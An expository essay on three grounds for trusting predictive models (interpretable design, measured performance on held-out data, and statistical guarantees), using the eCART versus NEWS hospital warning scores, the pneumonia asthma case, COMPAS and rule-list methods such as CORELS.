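# Grounds for trusting a predictive model: interpretable design, validation and statistical guarantees

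## Three grounds for trusting a predictive model

A predictive model is a rule, usually learned from data, that turns facts about a case into a predicted outcome or a probability. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, courts to estimate whether a defendant will be rearrested, and hospitals to estimate which patients are about to get worse. Before a model is used in a high-stakes decision, where a mistake can make someone lose their health, liberty or livelihood, somebody has to decide whether to trust it. Many of the most accurate models are too complicated for anyone to understand, and researchers have disagreed for decades about how much that should count against them.

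Suppose a hospital wants a warning when a patient on an ordinary ward is heading for intensive care or death. One option is the Royal College of Physicians' National Early Warning Score (NEWS). A nurse gives points for vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate, adds them up, and calls for help if the total is high. Another option is eCARTv5 (eCART from here on), a proprietary program that adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, each grown to correct the errors of the ones before it. Anyone can check a NEWS total on paper, which is not possible with eCART. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven system, and eCART performed clearly best. The authors' affiliations include AgileMD, the company that markets eCART, which is a reason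 for someone else to repeat the comparison. More complex scores did not always do better, since NEWS outperformed the Epic Deterioration Index, the most widely available of the AI-based scores.

eCART and the Epic index show two different ways for a model to be opaque. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or if its owner keeps it secret. eCART is complicated. The Epic index may or may not be, since, according to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, its maker has not published its structure, its parameters or how it was trained. COMPAS, a score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is probably a case of pure secrecy: Rudin infers from its documentation that people could read it if the owner released it.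 The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An owner can publish a secret model tomorrow, whereas publishing every tree in eCART would leave a ward doctor no wiser. *How the machine thinks* adds a third source of opacity, the reader's own lack of technical training, so a model that is plain to a statistician may still be closed to a nurse.

The hospital could accept a model because its staff have read it and it makes sense to them, because it performed well on patients whose outcomes were already known, or because a theorem limits how often it will be wrong. Kim and Doshi-Velez's *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* lists similar grounds for AI systems in general: interpretable models, empirical performance and properties guaranteed by design. It also includes openness about data and process, and inspection of outputs after the fact. The grounds can be combined, as in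 NEWS, which is both readable and tested, but people disagree about which of them a hospital can do without.

### Readable design

An interpretable model has a form that people can read and check directly, such as a short list of rules or a sum of curves. But the word is often used more loosely. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized researchers for repeatedly calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished several meanings of the word.

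*Simulatability* means that a person can work through every calculation from the model's inputs and parameters to its prediction in reasonable time. NEWS easily meets this standard, as does a decision tree with a handful of branches. A tree with thousands of branches does not, so Lipton denied that any family of models is inherently readable. A linear formula with enough terms can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A model can also be partly simulatable, since a person may be able to trace one patient's path through a tree that is far too large to take in whole.

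*Decomposability* requires only that each input, parameter and calculation have a meaning someone can put into words. A model that adds up twenty curves, one for age, one for blood pressure and so on, qualifies if its inputs are clear, even though no one would compute it in their head. A part with a clear meaning can still mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

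Lipton's third notion, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that fitting a linear model leads to a single answer, but in 2016 they could not prove this for deep neural networks.

Unlike all of these, a post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's prediction that a separate method produces afterwards, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that most affected the output or listing similar past cases. It is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model actually computed, and a plausible explanation is not necessarily faithful. Lipton observed that if human decision-makers are interpretable at all, it is in this post hoc sense. He also noted that people abuse such explanations, for example by using talk of "leadership" in college admissions to disguise discrimination.

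His categories are still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) classes decision trees of limited depth as simulatable and sums of curves as decomposable. The terms are not settled, though. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) reserves "interpretability" for a model's structure and "explainability" for its connection to existing scientific knowledge, but leaves open whether these are good definitions.

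An interpretable model lets people spot patterns that hold in the data but would be harmful to act on. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. Their risk was lower in the records because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed treatment would have withdrawn the care that was keeping them alive. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the pattern would have made its predictions more accurate. A doctor who could see how the model used asthma could have objected.

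### Measured performance

Someone who relies on measured performance needs a fair test of the model but does not need to read the model itself. A fair test scores the model on data kept separate from its training data, because a flexible enough model can fit its training cases almost perfectly and do badly on new ones. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described two such tests from his years as a consultant. His team built a formula for next-day ozone in Los Angeles from five years of weather records and tried it on the following two years, but the formula raised too many false alarms and the project failed. He also trained a decision tree on 25,000 chemical compounds to detect chlorine. The tree was 95 percent accurate both on compounds with chlorine and on those without when tested on 5,000 compounds set aside at random.

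*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses "internal validation" for a test on the population that supplied the training data and "external validation" for a test on people from another place, period or setting. The ozone test used cases from a later period, so it was external validation, the harder kind.

The table makes the usual measures easier to see by rescaling the results of Edelson and colleagues to whole numbers of patients per 1,000 admitted. Of those 1,000, 46 died on the ward or went from it to intensive care. The table uses each score's high-risk threshold, the value at which it triggers an urgent alarm.

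| | eCART (threshold 97) | NEWS (threshold 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, patient deteriorated | 35 | 31 |
| Alarm, patient did not | 94 | 111 |
| No alarm, patient deteriorated | 11 | 15 |
| No alarm, patient did not | 860 | 843 |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 67% |
| Specificity | 90% | 88% |
| Positive predictive value | 27% | 22% |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients who set off an alarm (35 of 46 for eCART). Specificity is the share of other patients who don't (860 of 954). Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct (35 of 129). Even with the better score, nearly three alarms in four are false, mainly because deterioration is rare. An error rate of about 10% among the 954 stable patients produces 94 false alarms, compared with 35 true ones. On a ward where 200 patients in 1,000 deteriorated, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about two alarms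 in three correct.

These figures also depend on the unit counted. The table counts each hospital stay once and credits an alarm at any time before the event. Edelson and colleagues also counted each score separately and checked whether the patient deteriorated within the next 24 hours. By that count, eCART's sensitivity drops to 42.5 percent and its positive predictive value to 23.3 percent. A buyer needs to know which unit was counted to interpret a sensitivity figure.

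They also depend on the threshold. At the lower, moderate-risk thresholds, each score catches about 39 of the 46, but eCART raises alarms on 203 patients to do so and NEWS on 318. The choice of threshold should depend on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed case. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of surgery for ovarian tumours. A surgeon who operates extensively whenever the probability of cancer reaches 10 percent accepts up to nine needless extensive operations for each one that a patient needed.

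The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the Yale data, eCART scored 0.895, NEWS 0.829 and the Epic index 0.808. The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every predicted probability by 100 would not change it, though doctors who believed the new numbers would send very sick people away. Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, must therefore be checked separately. Van Calster and colleagues also deny that there is any AUROC above which a model counts as useful.

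The number also doesn't carry over well from one set of patients to another. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reports 0.834 for eCART and 0.766 for NEWS on its retrospective data, both about 0.06 lower than at Yale. The hospitals and the method of sampling the scores both differed. The gap between the two models hardly changed, which suggests that comparing models on the same patients is more informative than either number alone.

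### Statistical guarantees

A test result describes the cases in the test. A statistical guarantee is a theorem about cases nobody has seen yet, and it holds only under stated assumptions. Breiman cited one from the mathematician Vladimir Vapnik, for a method known as the support vector machine. The method separates two classes of cases with a boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training cases, which are the "support vectors". If some boundary separates the training cases cleanly, then

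expected error on new cases ≤ expected number of support vectors / (N − 1),

where N is the number of training cases. With 10,001 training cases and 300 support vectors on average, the expected error is at most 3 percent. Nobody has to understand the boundary for this to hold. It may run through a space of tens of thousands of dimensions.

The bound averages over all the training sets that could have been drawn, so the model a hospital actually has could be worse. It also assumes that every case, old or new, is drawn independently from the same distribution. Some later guarantees need only exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling past and new cases would not change their joint distribution. Roughly, this means that nothing distinguishes today's patient in advance from the patients on file. The main example is conformal prediction, which uses calibration data, cases kept out of training,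 to build prediction sets. These are sets of possible answers that contain the true one at a stated rate. Their coverage is how often they actually contain it.

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a model was built or tested on and those it is used on. New equipment or a new admissions policy can cause it, as can staff who act on the predictions and so change the outcomes. Differences can be large even within one organisation. Across the seven Yale campuses, eCART's AUROC ranged from 0.866 to 0.931 and NEWS's from 0.784 to 0.870. Both were lowest on the campus with the oldest patients. A guarantee about the average patient in the system would not necessarily hold for that campus. In a comment printed with Breiman's paper, the statistician D. R. Cox warned that people often want predictions, such as the future course of an epidemic, under conditions quite unlike those in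 the data, and that formal statements of uncertainty are often only a lower bound on the real uncertainty.

### How the dispute took shape

The demand that a program give reasons goes back to expert systems, which ran on rules that specialists had written by hand. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) described how a physician who consults a human expert asks questions and expects the expert to show that the advice rests on sound medical principles. Swartout thought most physicians would reject a program that took in data and returned only an answer.

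Swartout's test case was a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful and poisonous doses are close together. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows used the program and asked whatever questions came to mind. Some asked how it had calculated a figure, which a translation of the code into English could explain. Others asked for the reasons behind its recommendations, such as why it had temporarily reduced a dose. The patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis, but a program can apply such a rule correctly without containing the medical knowledge behind it, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. Swartout therefore had a second program write the dosing program from medical facts and general principles and record each step, so that the record could supply the missing reasons.

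He wanted a justification, meaning reasons that support a prediction or decision, whether or not they describe how the model reached it. Readability alone does not provide this. A nurse can see that a fast pulse added points to a NEWS total, but she cannot tell from the chart why it added that many.

Breiman, by contrast, advised pursuing predictive accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards. He divided statisticians into two cultures. Those in the first assume a form for the process that produced the data, often a linear equation plus noise, and draw conclusions from the fitted equation. Those in the second treat the process as unknown and judge any method by how well it predicts. He put 98 percent of statisticians in the first culture and thought their approach had led them into irrelevant theory and doubtful science. He graded single decision trees A+ for interpretability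 and B for prediction, and random forests, in which many randomly varied trees vote, F for interpretability and A+ for prediction.

The second culture has since split. Eloyan (2021), in *Considerations Across Three Cultures*, distinguishes people who build interpretable algorithms from those who build complex ones and may explain them later. In 2019, Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models. That same year, a medical ethics essay in another journal, which did not discuss her work, argued that proven accuracy matters more than interpretability where nobody understands the causes well.

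Much of this depends on how much less accurate a readable model has to be. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues against Breiman from his own observation that very different models often predict about equally well. With 30 variables there are some 140,000 possible equations with five variables each, and many will have nearly the lowest error. She argues that such a large set of good models will usually include a simple one, provided the outcome is noisy, as it is in most medical and criminal justice data. Breiman's results fit her account only in part. Moving from a single tree to a forest cut the error in recognising printed letters from 12.4 to 3.4 percent, and in predicting diabetes only from 25.3 to 24.2 percent. But on a breast cancer data set, also medical, it halved the error, from 5.9 to 2.9 percent. She would add that his trees came from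 a 1984 method that did not search for the best tree. The hospital's comparison is limited in a similar way. NEWS is a points chart meant for use without a computer, and nobody in the Yale study fitted a readable model to the same records to see how close it could come to eCART.

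## Deciding which grounds a decision calls for

### When a readable model predicts just as well

Rudin argues against opaque models and proposes a rule that a regulator could adopt: for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Sellers would have to verify that no such model existed, and she thinks selling a black box when one did could count as false advertising. She also proposes a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are.

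Neither rule requires a hospital to give up accuracy. If two models predict equally well and staff can read one of them, choosing the readable one loses no performance and may gain something. That makes the rule hard to oppose as stated, and most of the disagreement is about how often a readable model predicts equally well. Rudin has never encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, though she grants that one may exist. Looking for a readable model also takes expertise that many organisations lack. For eCART, her weaker rule would at least have made someone look for one. She concedes that the stronger rule, applied too broadly, could drive companies out of fields where their models would do good.

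According to Rudin, the main benefit of an interpretable model is that its reader can combine the score with facts that are not in the data. COMPAS, the score used in American bail decisions, ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to weigh that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many of them don't know the score leaves it out. On a hospital ward, a nurse who knows that a patient has just climbed the stairs can see how many NEWS points came from a fast pulse and discount them, but she can't tell how much the pulse counted towards an eCART score.

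Reading the model solves only part of this problem. A published formula would show a judge that the current charge is missing, though a list of inputs would be enough for that. The formula would also show how much the listed facts already count toward the estimate, so the judge could avoid counting them twice. It would not show how much a violent charge should raise the estimate, because nobody has measured that.

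Rudin also complains that COMPAS needs more than 130 entries. If clerks get 1 percent of entries wrong, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130). This is an argument against long questionnaires, since a published formula with 130 inputs would be just as prone to these errors, although a defendant's lawyer could recalculate the score. Her point about incentives applies more directly to secrecy. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a mistyped entry, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. She rejects post hoc explanations as a substitute for a readable model, since they can misdescribe what the model computed.

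### When the opaque model predicts better

Rudin's rule does not cover an opaque model that is more accurate than any readable one. Alex John London, the philosopher who favoured proven accuracy in his 2019 medical ethics essay, was concerned with that case. He wrote that, unless something offsets the risk to patients, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice." *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes this line, his best known, in order to dispute it.

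London argues that where causal knowledge is thin, careful testing matters more than explanation. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because engineers know nearly all the causes that matter, but doctors usually lack that knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers had some theory behind them. Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, but trials proved them wrong. A mistaken theory of how drugs act led doctors to give women with advanced breast cancer high-dose chemotherapy and bone marrow transplants. London adds that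 a doctor's judgement is also opaque, and harder to test than a program.

The mastectomy example is a weaker objection to Rudin than it looks. The surgeons' theory was meant to explain how cancer spreads, whereas the points on a NEWS chart only show how the chart reaches its total. Rudin herself distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works. Failed medical theories are a reason not to trust advice merely because its rationale sounds right, which is a stronger objection to Swartout's demand for medical reasons than to hers. London's answer is that people who can read a model are tempted to mistake its associations for causes and then use it for a purpose nobody has tested it for. Hatherley and colleagues accept that the examples of aspirin and lithium refute the case for banning opaque systems outright. But a doctor willing to prescribe a drug whose mechanism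 is unknown might still prefer one whose mechanism is understood.

London and Rudin therefore disagree less than one might expect, because London objects to preferring less accurate models and Rudin's rule never requires choosing a less accurate model. They disagree more about how much accuracy on past records should count. The pneumonia case is the best test of that question because people cite it for both sides.

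### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records they reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. On another set their lead was only about 0.02. A less accurate method produced if-then rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying.

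In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the team asked its doctors about the rule, and they said it was probably a true pattern. Aggressive treatment, often in intensive care, was part of the reason. People with asthma also tend to notice breathing trouble early and seek help fast.

Nobody observed the neural network learning the asthma rule, although later accounts often say that it did. The rule-based system exposed the pattern, and the team inferred that a more accurate model trained on the same data must have learned it too. The team chose logistic regression, a readable model that had certainly learned the pattern, because people could find the error and correct it by changing a single weight.

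The team also knew ways to fix the network, such as retraining it without asthma patients or dropping the asthma variable. The team rejected the network because it could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home.

That worry was reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the old data sets, with 14,199 patients, of whom about 11 percent had died. Their model, a sum of curves plus a few terms for pairs of variables, matched the old networks in accuracy, according to Caruana. It had learned the asthma pattern, and it also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, probably for the same reason. The original team had missed both of these other patterns, even though it had readable models. A readable model lets people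 notice such patterns but doesn't guarantee that they will.

The repair itself involves more judgement than the story usually suggests. Each term in the newer model adds to a risk score *s*, and the predicted probability of death is

1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

A patient at average risk has a score of about −2.2, which gives a prediction of 10 percent. If asthma adds −0.3, an invented figure, the prediction falls to 7.6 percent. Deleting the asthma term brings it back to 10 percent, and changing the term's sign raises it to 13. If hardly any asthma patients went without aggressive care, the records can't show which correction is right, so doctors have to supply the number. The repaired model may also look worse on test records, because the original pattern still holds there. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), a set of lecture slides, recommends training the model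 with asthma included and then editing its term. If asthma were removed before training, other variables, such as wheezing, could presumably carry the same pattern where nobody would think to look for it.

London argues instead that the prediction was right, but for a different question. Given the care that hospitals normally provide, pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die. Someone deciding whom to admit needs to know who would die without that care, and the records don't show this for any group, because everyone's outcome partly reflects how they were treated. Editing the asthma term helps only the patients whom somebody happened to notice. London would first work out which question the data can answer, then test the model on that question and forbid other uses. Caruana agrees with much of this. He says that an insurer setting money aside for future care could use the unedited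 model, and that whether a model is correct depends on its use.

London is right about where the error came from. His remedy would have kept the neural network out of admissions decisions without anyone having to inspect it, but it would also have kept out every other model trained on those records, including the logistic regression. He suggests that with fuller data on treatment, even a simple model would learn that asthma is dangerous outside intensive care. But that requires data on enough asthma patients who did not get intensive care, and Caruana and colleagues point out that changing people's care to collect such data is usually unethical. A hospital that has to rely on its existing records needs both to ask what the recorded outcomes mean and to inspect the model. The first would have warned it that treatment distorts the outcomes, and the second would have shown it some of the patients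 affected. It would still need a trial of the edited model.

### Reliability as a substitute for reading

Someone who trusts a model only because it has been tested seems to be taking on faith any output they cannot check. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, addressed this problem for computer simulations, which run through more steps than anyone could inspect. They began with *process reliabilism*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared this to an espresso machine, where one good cup makes the next likely to be good only if the machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek's version, *computational reliabilism*, holds that a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

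Evidence of reliability then has to come from outside the calculation, and they name four sources:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it was written to solve, and validation checks its results against the world.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several different models and see whether they all lead to the same result.
- *Track record.* Methods that have worked before count in a program's favour, and known failures count against it.
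- *Expert knowledge.* On its own this is rather weak evidence, since experts have their quirks.

The Yale comparison is a form of validation for eCART. If a model built quite differently flagged the same patients, that would be evidence of robustness.

Goldman did not require people to know that the process they rely on is reliable, but Durán and Formanek require reasons for trusting the checks on it. In their example, a simulation starts from randomly placed agents. If the random-number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the result, however good the rest of the program is. But the test of the generator also needs support, and so does whatever supports that test. They admit in a footnote that they cannot say where this chain of support ends.

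Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator". The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy, careful data handling and tests on unfamiliar cases. The second is the scientific and expert knowledge that went into the model. The third is social, and covers whether the relevant community has debated, replicated and accepted the results. He thinks high accuracy is necessary but never enough.

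Durán's example is a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people. Its AUROC was 0.954. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggests that the first result was not simply memorisation. Durán still denies that the network's output would justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and Wu and Zhang drew on no research about either.

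The example doesn't quite prove that accuracy is insufficient. Durán doubts whether the network would do as well on a larger and more varied set of faces, and if it did not, ordinary external validation would be enough to reject it. His second indicator would be needed to reject the network only if its accuracy held up everywhere. London could accept Durán's concession that scientists can trust a program with no science built into it if they test its outputs afterwards, as they would test a proposed drug in clinical trials.

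A more serious objection is that someone still has to judge the indicators. Durán leaves open how to weigh them and what to do when they conflict. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) shows that a doctor who disagrees with a model often can't just defer to whichever of them is more reliable, because the answer can depend on how broadly they are compared. A model might be more reliable than doctors over all patients with chest pain but less reliable than one particular cardiologist on patients with a rare heart defect. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, finds the theory too vague to guide a hospital. In a 2021 medical version of it, a reliable model only has to be more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a slight improvement on a bad predecessor would count as reliable.

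Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that people who act on a result need their own justification for thinking it reliable, and that this usually takes an institution that divides up the work of checking. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes another indicator, complementarity, which means roughly that people and the model do better together than either does alone.

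Schmidt and Blatt's point is the most useful one for a hospital. A ward doctor can rely on eCART without understanding it, as long as somebody at the hospital or the regulator understands the validation studies well enough to reject the model. Without such a person, the hospital is relying on the seller rather than on measured performance.

### Whether accuracy reaches the patient

Hatherley and colleagues defend interpretable models on more practical grounds. Doctors may refuse to use a system they can't understand, which would give designers a reason to build readable systems even if the doctors were merely prejudiced. But the doctors may also be right, because an accurate warning saves a patient only if someone believes it and acts on it. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which people reject algorithms that would have helped them, especially after seeing a mistake and when they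 find the algorithm opaque. Doctors may also want something other than accuracy. In one interview study, some pathologists wanted a tool only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then examine themselves. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that the preference for accurate black boxes could itself be a lethal prejudice, since a less accurate but readable model may sometimes do more for patients.

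In the Yale figures, a small difference in trust could offset eCART's advantage over NEWS. Per 1,000 admissions, eCART correctly flagged 35 deteriorating patients and NEWS flagged 31. If staff acted on a hypothetical 70 percent of eCART's correct alarms and 80 percent of those from NEWS, they would reach about 25 patients either way. But Hatherley and colleagues offer no case in which a less accurate, readable model actually led to better outcomes. They also overstate their disagreement with London. He too wanted prospective trials that measure patient outcomes, and Grote credits him for it. Such trials would also capture the effects of distrust.

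Grote finds that opacity causes two main problems in medicine. People have more trouble judging whether a model will work in new places, and doctors have more trouble knowing when to overrule it. He thinks London's comparison with drugs fails for the first problem. If the people in a drug trial resemble the patients who will take the drug, the average effect often carries over to ordinary practice, but a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. Grote mentions a model for diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development. When staff tried it at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the photographs ungradable.

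This is a good reason to test a model wherever people plan to use it, but a weaker reason to prefer a readable one. Grote accepts that shifts of this kind threaten every statistical model, and thinks deep neural networks are especially vulnerable because they use so many inputs. The results from Yale don't show that readable scores are any steadier. The AUROC differed between the best and worst campus by 0.086 for NEWS and 0.065 for eCART. A readable model would also have struggled just as much with dark photographs.

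Grote's second problem depends on how the doctor's judgement compares with the model's. A radiologist who uses a model as a second reader is roughly its equal and can look at the same image. A doctor who receives a forecast of kidney failure based on a huge number of entries in the patient's record may have no comparable judgement. This doctor has a weaker case for overruling the model, and a mistake is harder to catch.

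Grote prefers interpretable design, with conditions. He doubts that a small decision tree could replace deep learning on medical images, so he looks to hybrids. His main example is a network, built by Barnett and colleagues, that assesses breast lumps in mammograms. It compares each lump with typical examples, using details that radiologists had marked, and shows which part of the image matched. Its AUROC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote notes that it is unclear how an unconstrained network would have compared, so we don't know how much performance, if any, the interpretable design lost. He would choose a model that people understand reasonably well and that works consistently in different places over one that performs very well in some conditions and fails badly in others. Most hospitals would probably agree. But he hasn't shown that interpretable models are more consistent,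 and he asks for more evidence himself.

### Four questions about the decision

The value of each ground depends on the decision, so neither camp's rule fits every case. A useful first question is how soon anyone finds out whether the model was right. An organisation that sees outcomes quickly can keep checking performance and withdraw a bad model. This is harder for lenders and courts, which wait a long time for outcomes and see only some of them. They don't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid or what a detained defendant would have done if released. Earlier decisions have shaped their records, as they did for the pneumonia patients. If the population changes, evidence of past performance also loses value, and so does a statistical guarantee that assumes new cases resemble old ones.

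The other two questions are about what reading the model would add. It adds most when the people using the score have relevant information that the model lacks, as Rudin's judges do. It also matters when the person affected can contest the result. Good average accuracy doesn't resolve a defendant's claim that the court has the wrong number of previous arrests, but a readable model lets both sides see how correcting the number would change the score. A readable model can still be inaccurate. When outcomes arrive late and the population keeps changing, it is hard to know how well any model works, readable or not, so the case for letting its score settle the matter is weaker.

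| Decision | Are outcomes observed soon? | Is the population stable? | Do users hold outside facts? | May the person contest the result? | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a mammogram | Partly. A biopsy soon settles a suspicious lump, but a missed cancer can take years to appear. | Only while equipment and patients stay similar. | Some, such as earlier scans and family history. | She can ask for a second reading. | Tests on the clinic's own images. A readable design if it costs little accuracy. |
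| Hospital alert | Yes, often within a day, but treatment changes them. | Partly. Patients differ between hospitals, and admission policies change. | Yes, from the bedside. | Rarely in time, though staff can overrule it. | Local tests, repeated, and a trial that measures patients' outcomes. |
| Loan | No. Repayment takes months or years, and refused applicants supply no outcome. | No. It changes with the economy. | Few if the decision is automatic. The applicant has them. | Often, and then needs usable reasons. | A readable model unless the seller shows a real loss of accuracy, with regular retesting. |
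| Bail | No. Rearrest may take months or years, and detained defendants supply no outcome. | Doubtful. Policing and laws change. | Yes, including the details of the current charge. | Yes, through a lawyer at a hearing. | A published, readable model with few inputs, and a judge free to depart from it. |

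## Fitting an interpretable model and measuring its cost in accuracy

A lender can tell whether an interpretable model would lose accuracy only if someone builds a good one on the same data. A program can fit a forest of hundreds of trees in minutes, but a model with only five rules needs each one to be well chosen, and finding the best five is a hard search problem.

### Rule lists and sparse trees

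A rule list is a simple kind of decision tree, written as a chain of if-then statements in which the first one that fits a case gives the prediction. Older methods fit both rule lists and decision trees greedily, adding the condition that reduces the error most, then the next, without revising earlier choices. Rudin notes that the resulting models may use 200 conditions where five would have predicted equally well.

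Newer methods look for the model that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

For a sparse tree, the penalty counts leaves (the end points of the branches) instead of rules. λ is the penalty for each additional rule or leaf. If λ is 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it reduces the training error by at least one percentage point.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called CORELS that finds the best rule list without trying every possible one, which would take far too long. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time. Later rules can't undo the mistakes and penalties a list already has, so the program can calculate the lowest total that an unfinished list could still reach. If that total is no better than that of the best complete list found so far, CORELS discards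 the unfinished list and every longer list that begins the same way. It also rejects any rule that covers too few cases to offset its penalty. When two unfinished lists contain the same conditions in a different order, it keeps only the more accurate one. Once CORELS has examined or discarded every possible list, it has proved that the best one it found is optimal.

CORELS spends most of its running time proving that the list it has found is the best one. On records of New York police stops, with λ at 0.01, it found the best list in about 0.008 seconds and then took about 70 seconds to show that no other list was better. With λ at 0.0025, which allows longer lists, the whole run took about 27 minutes.

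The proof covers only the training data and only lists built from conditions prepared in advance, such as "aged 21 to 23". The list may do worse on new cases, and another kind of readable model might do better. But if the best possible list is inaccurate, a poor search isn't the cause. A related method, GOSDT, finds provably optimal sparse trees.

### Additive models and point scores

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

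s = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

If x₁ is age, f₁(x₁) is the height of the age curve at this patient's age, and b is a starting value that is the same for every patient. For a yes-or-no outcome, as in the pneumonia model, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns the total s into a probability. As an invented example, suppose b is −3, being 80 adds 0.9 and breathing fast adds 0.7. Then s is −1.4 and the predicted risk is about 20 percent.

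Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. It can't represent a risk that rises at both low and high values, as with body temperature, unless someone adds extra terms by hand. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns the shape of each curve from the data. It starts with flat curves, takes the first input, and grows a very small tree that uses only that input to predict the model's current errors. It adds a small fraction of that tree to the input's curve, then moves on to the next input, cycling through all of them many times. The steps are small so that a pattern shared by several inputs isn't attributed to the first one alone. All the trees for one input add up to a single curve that can be plotted. The program can then fit a limited number of joint terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and temperature.

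Like eCART, an EBM adds up small trees that correct earlier errors. But ordinary boosted trees may each combine several inputs, so they can't be merged into one curve per input, as an EBM's can.

Point scores such as NEWS are simpler still, and people have drawn them up by hand for about a century. Rudin mentions a parole score from 1928 that gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant. Rounding the weights of a logistic regression produces a point score quickly but can make it less accurate. Three warning signs with weights of 0.4 would each round to zero, although together they add 1.2. A program called RiskSLIM searches directly for whole-number points, for example between −10 and 10. It minimises a measure of how badly the probabilities fit the outcomes, plus a penalty of λ for every input with a non-zero score. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months adding, removing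 and rounding variables by hand before he used RiskSLIM.

### COMPAS and the three-rule list

CORELS produced a rule list as an alternative to COMPAS, using records from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

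Angelino and colleagues tested this approach by cross-validation. They divided the records into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The lists were right 66.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 66.0 percent for COMPAS when a medium or high score counted as a prediction of rearrest. An even shorter list that used only age and prior convictions was about as accurate.

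That result is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS in Broward County, but weaker evidence about complex models in general, because COMPAS may not be complex. Experts designed it, and its user guide describes the violent-risk score as a weighted sum of five terms. Random forests, support vector machines and boosted trees trained on the same records provide a better test, and they showed no significant advantage over the rule lists. Accuracy varied by nearly two percentage points from one part of the data to another, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a point, but it would probably have detected a large one.

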